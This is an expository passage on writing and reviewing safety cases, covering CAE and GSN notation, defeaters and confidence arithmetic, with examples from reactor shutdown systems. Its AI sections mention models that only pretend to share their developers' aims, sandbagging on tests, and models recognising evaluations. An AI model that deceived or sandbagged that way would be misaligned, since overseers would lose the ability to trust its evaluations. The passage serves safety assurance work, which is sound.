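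This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each bid counts once, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid. Lee and colleagues also misapply their limit. They define it as a limit on the difference between the two processes, but compare it with the new process's own rate of 2.8%. Under that test, a process with a rate of 4.9% would have passed as no worse than one with 3.0%. Two reviewers can also agree with each other while both are unfair to the same bidder, so consistency alone can't support the word "fair".

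### The case against deployment-only arguments

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticize safety cases for advanced AI more broadly. They say AI researchers borrow the name and prestige of safety cases from industries like aviation but leave out most of the method. In those industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is taken out of service. AI researchers usually write one for the decision to release a finished model.

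Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which engineers call safe based on both test results and the design decisions that made failure unlikely. They think an AI developer who tests only the finished model is arguing that it is safe because nobody found a problem. They warn that this can turn into "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to approve a decision they have already made.

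They would start by listing the hazards, then remove those that developers can, reduce the rest, and name someone responsible for accepting what remains. Their own example uses GSN and covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The evidence that these hazards are controlled comes from development, deployment and the period after release. A cyber case in this style would include what the developer did before and during training to limit dangerous abilities.

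People who write cases like the template have several replies. One is that Goemans and colleagues openly limited their template to deployment and expected other cases to cover training decisions. Another is that if a model can't help attackers, its history is mostly irrelevant. This was a good reply in 2024, but it doesn't work for a model that can help them. Even in an inability case, the way a developer trained a model may affect how likely it is to sandbag.

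The strongest reply is that engineers choose what an engine can do, while AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues make this point at length, and it means that developers have to rely on tests more for AI than for engines. They should still record their decisions, though. A developer who decided to train a model on more cybersecurity tasks, for example, knew in advance which ability was likely to grow.

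The GSN example also has gaps. It covers only two of many hazards, and much of its evidence comes from published research instead of tests of one particular model. These gaps are forgivable because Feakins and colleagues present the example as an illustration, but the template's gaps are forgivable for the same reason.

### What developers have published

It is unclear whether any developer of advanced AI models has published a complete case in CAE notation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, contains eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims. They include:

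- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown is very unlikely.
- Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.
- "Threat modeling is sufficient."

The last of these serves as a side-claim, since the other claims could all be true even if the developer had overlooked a threat. The claim about covert capabilities resembles an inability claim. But most of the words that express confidence, such as "unlikely", are inside the claims, so a CAE author would have to explain how those levels of confidence combine.

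Four sub-claims support the claim that unknown, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be harmful, the training that the developer actually used, and tests of the finished models. Each sub-claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion can be justified if the four kinds of evidence are independent. But if a model could make all four misleading in the same way, they add little to each other, like reports from two inspection teams that used the same incomplete specification. CAE would require a side-claim that the four are independent, along with a defense of it.

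The report also lists limitations, such as the chance that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes a review by Claude, which may find mistakes but can't replace an independent review, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

In September, Anthropic revised its description of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". It explained that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, a reason the August report had already discussed. Goemans and colleagues wanted developers to plan for such revisions. In a CAE case, a reader could also see which claim the incidents had weakened and which other claims depended on it.

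## Reviewing a finished case

A reviewer has to find out which claims a weakness affects, and this is easier in a sensible order. Reviewers don't rebuild the case. Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to understand why the system should be safe, follow the reasoning from the evidence to the top, and look very closely at a few parts. The regulator's reviewer could go through the shutdown case like this:

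1. Check that every branch ends in evidence, a declared assumption or an accepted doubt.
2. Read each argument step with its side-claim, and ask whether the claim could be false even if everything beneath it were true.
3. Check that each record is reliable and that it would probably look different if the claim were false.
4. Search the whole case for defeaters.
5. Decide, and write down why.

Checking the steps before the evidence saves work. If the division into four parts leaves something out, the owner may have to change the sub-claims, and a reviewer who started with the evidence may have spent a month on valve tests that no longer matter. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend investigating doubts about the reasoning first, then those that would force the widest changes.

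One method ranks the remaining doubts by a score. The score is a weighted sum of the probability that a doubt is right and the confidence the case would gain if someone refuted it, divided by the effort of finding out. Adding the two seems like a mistake. With equal weights and effort, a doubt that is 90% likely to be right but whose refutation would add no confidence scores 0.9, while a doubt with 0.4 for both scores 0.8. Multiplying would give 0 and 0.16, which is a more sensible order.

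### Where the branches end

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives each claim one of three values, starting from the ends of the branches: true, false or unsupported.

| End of the branch | Value |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The measured claim above it counts as true if the record exists |
| A declared and justified assumption | True |
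| An accepted and justified doubt | The doubt counts as false, so it blocks nothing |
| A reference to another case | The value of that case's top-level claim |
| A claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |

In most steps, the upper claim is true if the side-claim and all the sub-claims are true, and unsupported otherwise. One unsupported side-claim or sub-claim is therefore enough to leave the top-level claim unsupported, though this does not make it false.

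Suppose the owner of the shutdown system has now run 30,000 simulated demands on the software without a failure. The reviewer still finds two gaps in the case. Nothing supports the claim about the wiring, and the owner never divided the claim about shared causes of sensor failure into separate hazards.

This check is quick but weak, because a case would pass even if its owner marked the top-level claim itself as an assumption. The reviewer should therefore read every assumption and accepted doubt, along with the reasons for each.

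### Trying to refute the claim

People tend to look for information that confirms what they already believe (confirmation bias). An owner who wants to run the plant will easily find reasons to be impressed by 30,000 successful tests. To try to refute the claim, the owner instead has to imagine a plant in which it is false, then ask whether anything in the case would look different.

Rushby applies this to argument steps with an example from aircraft software. Engineers claim that a program's detailed requirements correctly represent the system requirements. A reviewer imagines that the detailed requirements include behaviour absent from the system requirements. The sub-claim that the detailed requirements comply with the system requirements doesn't rule this out. A second sub-claim, that each detailed requirement traces back to a system requirement, should rule it out. But if the engineers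 traced only the conditions they had written out, they may have missed an "else" clause, which covers every other situation.

To test the evidence, Rushby suggests imagining a faulty system that could pass the checks. Suppose the shutdown computer stops sending trip signals after 49.7 days, when its 32-bit millisecond counter overflows. If the testers restarted it before every simulated demand, all 30,000 tests would succeed. The owner could respond with a formal proof that covers runs of any length. In other systems, an engineer might argue that the program keeps nothing in memory between cycles, so long runs are no different from short ones. That argument would fail here because the counter keeps its value from one cycle to the next.

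Outsiders are often better at reviewing a case than the people who wrote it. Rushby notes that motivated outsiders are effective critics of other people's arguments, and Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in challengers from outside the company. They also give developers a checklist of biases, with questions such as whether someone on the team has been challenging the argument throughout.

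Some engineers build the whole case by eliminative argumentation, starting from "the system is unsafe" and trying to refute every reason why it might be. Rushby likes using defeaters to test a case but not as its main structure. He argues that the best objections are about how the system is supposed to work, so someone has to explain that first. There is also no way to know when a list of objections is complete. Counting the objections a case has survived doesn't help much either, because an author can raise the count by adding many similar, easy ones.

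### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and the developers of eliminative argumentation later added undermining ones. Each could apply to the claim about the shutdown software:

| Kind | What it attacks | Example | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Release 4.2 failed to send a trip signal at another plant | That plant had changed the software |
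| Undercutting | The inference | The tests used only slow temperature rises | The software handles fast rises in the same way |
| Undermining | The evidence | The test rig counted late signals as successes | The original log shows that no signal was late |

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. If another kind of defeater is right, the claim may still be true, but the owner has lost a reason to believe it.

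Rushby doubts that this classification helps human reviewers much. He also thinks undermining defeaters don't belong in steps from sub-claims to a claim, because a reviewer judging such a step accepts the sub-claims for the moment and checks them separately. The three kinds are still a useful checklist, because a reviewer who has raised ten objections to the evidence and none to the inferences has probably neglected the inferences.

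In Adelard's ASCE software, a defeater is an oval like a claim, but red instead of blue. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend drawing it beside the node it challenges. A rebutting defeater points to a claim, an undercutting one to an argument node and an undermining one to evidence. A defeater that points to an argument or evidence node affects the claim above that node. The affected claim becomes unsupported as soon as someone adds the defeater, even if the defeater contains only "I think there is something wrong here".

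### An exchange about the valve springs

The owner had accepted the doubt about the valve springs because they matter only if the power fails during a demand. The reviewer suspects that a power cut would itself cause one:

```
ASSUMPTION    A valve spring that passes its yearly
              test works until the next one.
                 ^
                 |
DEFEATER 1    A power cut causes a demand.
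(reviewer)       ^
                 |
                 +--- The coolant pumps stop in a
                 |    power cut.
                 |      (electrical drawings)
                 +--- The plant overheats without
                      the pumps.
                        (cooling analysis)
```

The owner replies that the drawings are older than the plant's backup battery:

```
DEFEATER 1    A power cut causes a demand.
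                 ^
                 |
DEFEATER 2    A power cut does not cause a demand.
(owner)          ^
                 |
                 +--- SIDE-CLAIM: A power cut can heat
                 |    the plant only by stopping the
                 |    pumps.
                 |      (analysis of the design)
                 +--- The battery runs the pumps for
                 |    30 minutes.
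                 |      (battery test)
                 +--- Staff can stop the plant by hand
                      within 15 minutes.
                        (timed drill)
```

Defeater 2 is an exact defeater, so if it is true, Defeater 1 is false. The reviewer then reads the battery test report and finds that the test ran only one of the two pumps. This becomes an undermining defeater against the test. The owner repeats the test with both pumps and corrects the sub-claim to 18 minutes, which is still long enough for the staff to stop the plant.

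| What happens | Defeater 1 | The assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer raises the doubt | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The reviewer adds the drawings and the analysis | True | Unsupported |
| The owner adds Defeater 2 with its evidence | False | True |
| The reviewer challenges the battery test | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The owner repeats the test | False | True |

If the owner had shown only that the drawings were out of date, Defeater 1 would have become unsupported instead of false. The assumption would also have remained unsupported, because nobody would have shown that the pumps keep running.

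Bloomfield and colleagues' own example has a similar result. An electrician argues that a new light works because its bulb, switch and wiring are all OK. An objector replies that any of them might soon fail. The electrician answers with evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but that evidence doesn't cover the switch or the wiring, so the objection stands. The best response is to change the case so that "OK" means working now and for a stated time.

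If the owner keeps an answered defeater in the diagram, the defeater needs an explanation of what changed. Otherwise, a later reader may not understand the objection, because it was raised against an earlier version of the case.

The owner can also accept a doubt, such as the possibility that the battery fails. Suppose the plant has a power cut every five years, the battery fails in 1 power cut in 100, and the springs independently fail in 1 in 100. Both would fail in the same power cut, causing an unstopped overheating, about once in 50,000 years. The plant's rules allow one in 1,000 years, so this doubt uses 2% of the limit. The limits for the four parts already add up to the whole limit, so the owner has to lower at least one of them, perhaps by showing that the valves fail on at most 3 demands in 10,000 instead of 4.

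Bloomfield and Rushby would call this doubt minor, meaning that it is acceptable by itself but many like it might not be. Fifty such doubts would use up the plant's whole limit. In their terms, a doubt is significant if it is too large to accept even alone, and negligible if many similar ones together would still be harmless. If the doubt is that an argument step might be wrong, they don't allow the author to accept it, and someone has to investigate it.

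### Fallacies in three published cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues wanted to see how common bad reasoning is in real safety cases. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, they looked for publicly available safety arguments, found eight, and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently read all three and marked faulty reasoning, then compared notes and agreed on a final list.

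| Case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European air traffic as a single system | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

All three cases contained fallacies. The first gave four premises for the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one was relevant. The others stated that someone had specified parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training was any good. The third case divided the airspace into regions but didn't consider what happens when one region's controller hands an aircraft over to the next.

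The reviewers often found different errors. Only 4 of the 29 errors in the first case were on both lists, and each reviewer found two ambiguous passages that the other missed. Part of the difference is harmless, because Reviewer B marked every instance of an inference that appeared many times, while Reviewer A stopped after the first few.

The third case doesn't have this problem. One reviewer found 10 errors and the other found 8, with 4 in common, so together they found 14. If they worked independently and all the errors were equally easy to find, a standard estimate of the true number is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, so they probably missed about six. Some errors are harder to find than others, so the true number may be higher. A regulator should therefore use at least two reviewers and have them work separately before they compare notes.

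The study is small, and Greenwell and colleagues chose the cases for readability, so it can't show how common fallacies are in safety cases generally. The two air traffic cases were also preliminary. None of the three cases used CAE, but the same errors would probably occur in CAE, since an author can put an irrelevant sub-claim under a claim in any notation. A CAE side-claim about the regions might have helped if the author had written one, because the author would have had to state that regions that are safe separately are also safe together.

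### What software can check

A computer can reliably apply the rules for true, false and unsupported claims. ASCE has a plugin that shows which claims lack support and which defeaters are still active. Another plugin translates a case into a logic program, in which each argument step becomes a rule such as "the claim is true if its side-claim and sub-claims are true and no defeater applies". In May 2024, the plugin that checks a case did not yet handle claims that evidence or an exact defeater had shown to be false.

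These tools don't interpret the words in the nodes. In the flight training example, software could confirm that every premise had evidence beneath it without detecting that three of the four were irrelevant.

ASCE also treats each argument step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a box that reviewers tick, because a defeater records what is wrong. But a step nobody has read looks the same as one that five experts have approved, so reviewers should keep a separate record of what they have checked.

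Language models can read the words, and researchers have tried using them to review cases and propose defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work on finding defeaters covers only the stage when a case is first written, with little attention to recording them for later audits. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 requirements for a good record. Their card covers what the defeater is, who raised it and when, why it matters, where it applies and how the developers dealt with it. A card for the power cut could include an instruction to reopen the question if anyone replaces the battery or the pumps.

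Gohar and colleagues meant the cards to work across notations, so the cards should suit CAE as well as GSN. But the researchers tried them on only two systems and left user studies for later, so it isn't clear that the cards help reviewers find or fix more errors.

Using a language model to propose defeaters is safer than using it to approve a case. A person can check an objection that the model raises, but can't easily tell what the model missed when it approves a case. However, every unanswered defeater leaves the top-level claim unsupported, so if a model produces 200 weak objections, the owner has to answer all of them before the case is complete.

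### Calculating confidence in the whole case

Even after a reviewer has answered every objection, some doubt remains about each part of the case. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate what this doubt implies for the claim in their expanded cyber case that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within 7 days. They used CAE, so their results apply to it directly.

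The claim has seven components. One is the side-claim for the main step. The other six are the evidence for each of three sub-claims and a side-claim about each piece of evidence. There are two simple ways to combine the confidence p in each component:

Product: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

With invented values between 0.6 and 0.9, the product is about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the second method gives a negative result, which guarantees nothing and which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0.

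They then asked how much confidence each component needs for the claim to reach 95%. For the product, this is the seventh root of 0.95. For the sum, the seven components have to share a total doubt of 5%, so each can have only 0.05 / 7. The same calculation works for a larger case:

| Components | Needed in each, by product | Needed in each, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.27% | 99.29% |
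| 100 | 99.949% | 99.95% |

Probably no one could be 99.95% sure that staff will follow an emergency procedure. If confidence in each of the 100 components were 99%, the product would be 37%, and the doubts would add up to 100%, so the sum would not guarantee any minimum confidence in the case.

Only the product assumes that components are independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods do. Suppose two components each have 90% confidence. The chance that both are true is 81% if they are independent, 90% if one mistake would make both false, and 80% if they can never be false together. The sum of doubts gives 80% in every case, so it may be too low but is never too high. Both methods require that the components together guarantee the claim, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby apply them only after checking the reasoning.

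These numbers also depend on expert judgements, which may differ widely. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts usually give estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and copies of one model may all overlook the same things.

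The methods also give more thorough arguments lower scores, since every new component with any doubt lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that smaller steps can deserve more confidence. For example, two steps at 97% each give 94%, compared with 90% for one big step. They also allow assessors to adjust the results by hand, though Barrett and colleagues point out that this makes the results more subjective.

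Bloomfield and Rushby don't trust the absolute figures. Modern aircraft are much safer than such calculations would suggest, partly because the methods don't account for how backup systems hide small faults. They use the numbers mainly to compare parts of a case and find the weak ones. In Rushby's example, ten components at 99% give about 90%. Lowering one component to 50% reduces the result to 46% by the product and 41% by the sum, so the other nine can't make up for a single weak component.

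A modest confidence figure can still be useful together with tests. If a system without faults never fails, then:

probability of failure on demand = probability that it fails if faulty × (1 − confidence that it has no faults)

If the owner were 90% confident that the shutdown system has no dangerous faults, tests would need to show only that a faulty system fails on at most 1 demand in 100, because 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 demands instead of 2,995. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this calculation simplifies a lot.

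### The decision

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that reviewers end with a "sentencing statement", which explains their decision and why they are entitled to make it. They have to show that they understand the system and its use, can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and have actively looked for doubts. They also have to name evidence that could have proved the claim wrong, which is hard for someone who has only looked for confirmation.

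Reviewers can decide that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case isn't good enough to tell. For the shutdown system, they have to choose the third. Nothing found so far shows that the system is dangerous, but the owner still has no evidence about the wiring and hasn't finished the argument about shared causes of sensor failure.

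## Choosing between CAE, Goal Structuring Notation and prose

The two gaps the reviewer found in the shutdown case could have occurred in any notation, but the notation affects which parts of an argument authors have to write down and how easily readers can find them. The main alternatives to CAE are GSN and prose.

### One argument in two notations

GSN has more symbols than CAE, but most have a rough counterpart:

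| GSN | CAE | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | Only the name |
| Strategy | Argument node | GSN authors often leave it out, while the CAE blocks require it |
| Solution | Evidence | Only the name |
| Context | Text in the claim node, or an optional hexagonal note | People disagree about what a GSN context means |
| Assumption | A claim or side-claim with nothing beneath it | A CAE author can add support later |
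| Justification | The written justification | GSN gives it its own node |
| Arrow from a goal down to its support | Arrow from support up to a claim | The direction |
| Diamond for "undeveloped" | A claim without support | GSN marks the gap |
| Challenge | Defeater | GSN added challenges in 2021 |

Suppose the plant has two valves and the owner wants to show that both close in a power cut. In GSN, the argument might look like this:

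```
GOAL         When the power fails, both valves close
 |           within 10 seconds.
 |
 +-- CONTEXT: "The power fails" means that the plant
 |   loses both the mains and the battery.
 |
STRATEGY     Consider each valve separately.
 |
 +-- JUSTIFICATION: If each valve closes in time,
 |   both do.
 +-- ASSUMPTION: A valve that passes its yearly test
 |   works equally well until the next one.
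 |
 +-- GOAL: Valve A closed within 10 seconds in its
 |   latest test without power.
 |     SOLUTION: Test report A
 +-- GOAL: Valve B closed within 10 seconds in its
     latest test without power.
       SOLUTION: Test report B
```

In CAE, the definition goes into the claim, the justification goes into the argument node, and the assumption becomes a side-claim:

```
CLAIM        When the power fails (both the mains and the
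             battery), both valves close within 10 seconds.
                ^
                |
ARGUMENT     Consider each valve separately. If each
             closes in time, both do.
                ^
                |
                +--- SIDE-CLAIM: A valve that passes its
                |    yearly test works equally well until
                |    the next one.
                +--- SUB-CLAIM: Valve A closed within 10
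                |    seconds in its latest test without
                |    power. (test report A)
                +--- SUB-CLAIM: Valve B closed within 10
                     seconds in its latest test without
                     power. (test report B)
```

If the manufacturer later tests how quickly the springs weaken, the CAE author can put the results beneath the side-claim. The GSN author has to replace the assumption with a goal, because a GSN assumption is a statement that readers accept without further argument. But a GSN reader can immediately see that the owner has assumed something, while a CAE reader has to notice that the side-claim has nothing beneath it.

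### What a context node means

The context node in the valve example is harmless because it only defines a term. Others are less clear. The GSN standard's control-system example attaches a context called "Control System Definition" to the goal that the system is acceptably safe. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, gives three ways to read it:

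- The real system matches the definition.
- The definition identifies which system the argument is about.
- The reader can look in this document for details.

The first reading is a claim that someone has to check. The second can't be true or false. The third could affect the argument in almost any way, since nobody knows which details a reader will use.

The standard forbids authors to use context to support a claim, which rules out the first reading. But in the insulin pump argument by Hawkins and colleagues, the pump's safety depends on whether the hazard list in a context node is complete. Graydon concludes that the two uses contradict each other.

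This could hide a danger if two people review different parts of a case. One takes the hazard list as a definition, so she doesn't check whether it is complete. The other reviews a lower part of the argument and assumes the first reviewer checked the list. The plant could then go into service with a hazard that nobody has considered.

Graydon proposes that every context have the form "X: Y", and that readers understand the argument as if Y replaced X throughout. An author may not define a term twice for the same node or define it in terms of itself. In his version of the pump argument, "credible hazards" becomes "identified credible hazards", and a new goal states that the hazard log contains all credible hazards. He admits this can take more words, but thinks the clarity is worth it.

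His proposal doesn't apply to CAE, which has no context element, but CAE authors can make a similar mistake. If the owner writes "software release 4.2" in a claim, one reader may take it as a description of the software under discussion, while another may think someone has checked which release the plant runs. The owner needs a separate claim to say that the release has been checked.

### What speaks for each diagram

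GSN has better public documentation than CAE. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, is free. It covers reusable patterns, splitting large cases into modules, confidence arguments and a review process. Adelard, which developed CAE, helped to write the standard.

Auditors may also expect GSN. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used to prepare every case twice. It wrote one version in GSN for outside auditors and built the other as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that combines probabilities, to convince its own engineers.

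Hobbs complained that GSN had few ways to express doubt, couldn't show which piece of evidence mattered most, and used no numbers. The 2021 standard partly addresses the first complaint. The other two also apply to basic CAE, because its nodes don't show how much each piece of evidence matters.

GSN's extra symbols also take up space. In the standard's control-system example, 8 of the 22 nodes are contexts, assumptions or justifications. CAE diagrams have fewer kinds of node to learn, and an author who uses the blocks has to state why each step holds. That requirement seems most valuable for a new kind of system, where reviewers are likely to question the reasoning itself.

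### Text instead of a diagram

Some people, including the NASA researcher C. M. Holloway, find diagrams harder to follow than words. In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), Holloway rewrote a version of the control-system argument in five text formats: ordinary prose, prose with labels such as "claim" and "evidence", a numbered outline, a proof with a reason beside each statement, and nested brackets like those in the programming language LISP.

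In the proof format, the valve argument is very short:

| Statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Each valve closed within 10 seconds in its latest yearly test without power | Test reports A and B |
| 2. A valve that passes its yearly test works equally well until the next one | Assumed |
| 3. When the power fails, both valves close within 10 seconds | 1, 2 |

This format can reveal missing premises. In the outline, Holloway claims only that the primary protection system reached integrity level 4. In the proof, Holloway adds a separate line stating that the system's hazards require level 4, and a reviewer can ask where that requirement came from.

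Prose is the easiest format to read, but mistakes in it are easy to miss. Holloway's prose version includes a promise to show that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated". He presumably meant "eliminated" instead of the second "identified". As written, the claim is true of any list of identified hazards, however dangerous.

Still, a good writer can argue clearly in prose. Lawyers and philosophers rely on it for complicated arguments, and Holloway reports that the most cogent and easily understood safety case in his earlier research was written in prose. He expected text to become the main format for safety cases, with diagrams supporting it. This hasn't happened, but authors can combine the two by putting a short narrative beside each part of a diagram.

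### Moving a case between tools

Adelard's ASCE software can export a case in either notation as a Word, web or PDF document. Several tools, including ASCE, can also exchange cases through the standard format SACM.

A draft annex for SACM version 2.4 from OMG maps both notations onto the format. Claims, evidence and the links between them carry across, although software has to reverse the direction of GSN's arrows. Other things can change on the way:

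- **Side-claims.** The CAE mapping has no entry for them, so a side-claim would probably arrive as an ordinary sub-claim. The logic would survive, but readers could no longer see which claims explain why the step holds.
- **Justifications.** A GSN justification gets the label "axiomatic" by default. If its author wrote "the list of hazards is complete", a doubtful statement would arrive as an axiom.
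- **Contexts.** A GSN context becomes an artifact, the same category as a test report. If it contains a factual claim, nothing in the new file shows that someone should check whether it is true.
- **Connection rules.** One line of the draft allows an argument to support another argument, which the CAE blocks forbid.

Someone who knows the case should therefore read it again after a conversion, starting with the side-claims and contexts.

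### Experiments on notation

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of a safety argument. In 2019 he cited it as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. He attributed this to GSN authors setting out to find an argument that the system is safe. Someone who writes a CAE case without looking for defeaters does the same.

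His company's later experience supports this explanation. BlackBerry QNX prepared six cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and all satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, it added eliminative argumentation to GSN and found more than 20 problems it had previously missed. For example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check with every change. They had always said yes when asked whether they did this. But when someone asked whether they could think of an exception, some said that people didn't always repeat the check after revising a change.

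This is one company's account of its own work, and the engineers may have looked harder in 2018 for other reasons. But the useful change seems to have been the question they asked, which a CAE author can also ask.

The best-documented experiment tested Toulmin's six elements, which are related to CAE but not identical to it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (2004), Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues gave each of 22 employees of a research company one of two articles, both about three pages long. One argued that better health care in the United States can be cheaper, and the other that the Saudi monarchy would fall within ten years. The researchers had deliberately left gaps in both arguments.

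The participants rated the argument's soundness on a five-point scale, worked through a short tutorial, sorted the argument into Toulmin's elements and rated it again.

| | Health care | Saudi monarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 10 |
| Change in rating after sorting | 0.6 points less sound | 0.2 points sounder, not statistically significant |
| How easy the sorting was (1 = easy, 5 = hard) | 2.9 | 3.0 |

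So the method helped people find weaknesses in one article but not in the other. Even the positive result is fragile, because it is significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes that any real effect would be in the expected direction. The study also had no control group, so people may have become more critical just because they read the article twice.

The participants' diagrams varied a lot. Those for the Saudi article listed between 1 and 22 grounds and used between 98 and 1,205 words. The article contained no rebuttals, but nine of the ten participants wrote at least one. They may have spotted objections that the article ignored, which would be useful, but their task was to record its argument.

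Cheikes and colleagues advised caution about the claimed value of such tools. Adelman, Lehner and colleagues (2007) published the experiment in a journal under the same title. The participants had about 24 minutes of training, so the results may not apply to safety engineers with years of practice.

None of this work compared people reading the same argument in CAE and in GSN. Holloway wrote in 2008 that apparently nobody had run an adequate experiment comparing notations, partly because one would be hard to design. A company should therefore probably choose the notation that its regulator accepts and its staff already know. If that leaves a choice, I'd use CAE with side-claims for an unfamiliar system, GSN for a large case that reuses standard patterns, and a numbered outline for an argument that fits on a page or two.

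### What a large case costs

Viger, Joyce and colleagues measured the work that went into an assurance case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*. The collider's protection system has to remove the particle beams within 400 microseconds of a failure, before they damage the machine. Detecting the failure takes up to 80 microseconds, passing on the signal up to 120, and removing the beams up to 178, for a total of at most 378.

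A doctoral student and three engineers from a company that specialises in assurance cases built the case in about three months, using CERN's public documents. They used eliminative argumentation, which extends GSN, partly because they already knew the method.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size | 506 nodes, including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 1 assumption |
| Recorded effort | 91.9 workdays, or about 735 hours at 8 hours a day |
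| Changes during the work | 2,543, or about 5 per node |
| Defeaters that the public documents did not detail | 10 |

Viger and colleagues call the cost negligible beside the roughly $200 million that CERN spent on the protection system. This seems right, since even at a hypothetical rate of $1,500 a day, the work would cost about $138,000, less than 0.1% of that sum. But the recorded effort excludes the time of the three CERN experts who reviewed the case. The company had also audited parts of the system before, so a team without that experience might need longer.

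The benefit is harder to judge. CERN's experts agreed that all 102 doubts the team had considered relevant were relevant, and identified 6 the team had missed. This gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 102 / 108, or 94%. But the recall covers only doubts that one of the groups noticed, so a danger both overlooked would not lower it. The 10 extra defeaters were missing from public documents, but CERN may still have considered them.

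The study also didn't test whether another method would have found as much for the same effort, and several of its authors work for the company whose software the team used. The study is good evidence that a small team can build a large case with fairly little effort, but weaker evidence that the case made the collider safer.

Some of its practical lessons apply to any notation. The team had used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same action, and reviewers couldn't tell whether the differences mattered, so the team agreed on common terms. Each person wrote about one subsystem, and the group met regularly to look for connections. They found six places where one branch depended on another, all beneath defeaters, because asking what could go wrong with one part had led them to the others.

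### A reactor trip case from the assessor's side

An assessor can also write a case. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, used CAE to show how an assessor might examine an application, with advice from an expert assessor. Their example is a system that shuts down, or "trips", a nuclear reactor. The assessor's case is separate from the applicant's and covers one worry, that a fault elsewhere could make the system miss a trip:

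```
No credible failure in the systems that send signals
directly to the protection system causes a missed trip.
 |
 +-- The design protects against:
 |    |
 |    +-- single random failures
 |    +-- systematic failures that can affect several
 |    |   parts at once
 |    +-- all other failures
 |
 +-- Operation and maintenance keep the equipment able
     to do its job.
```

The assessor checks that the applicant has identified, characterised and addressed each random failure. Each of these claims needs evidence that the method was suitable and that the engineers applied it properly. Any of the three steps can fail separately. At Fukushima, for example, the operators had identified tsunamis as a hazard and had a seawall, but they had underestimated how high the water could rise.

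The branch for "all other failures" makes the list complete only by definition. Nobody can test for these failures in advance, as with novel attacks in the AI template, so the applicant has to rely on indirect protection, such as simple designs and different kinds of backup.

Gao and colleagues also found that a tree makes some connections hard to show. For example, the design affects how staff maintain the equipment, but design and maintenance are in separate branches. They recommend putting the parts most likely to change low in the tree, so that a change affects less of the argument. They warn that people usually build a case from the top down, although its logic runs from the bottom up, which makes it tempting to accept any evidence that fits a claim they have already written.

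They see no clear advantage in an assessor writing one large case rather than several small ones, each about a particular concern. The shutdown system's reviewer could write a small case with the top-level claim "No power failure causes a missed shutdown". It would cover the sensors, software, wiring and valves, and the reviewer could use it whether the owner had submitted CAE, GSN or prose.
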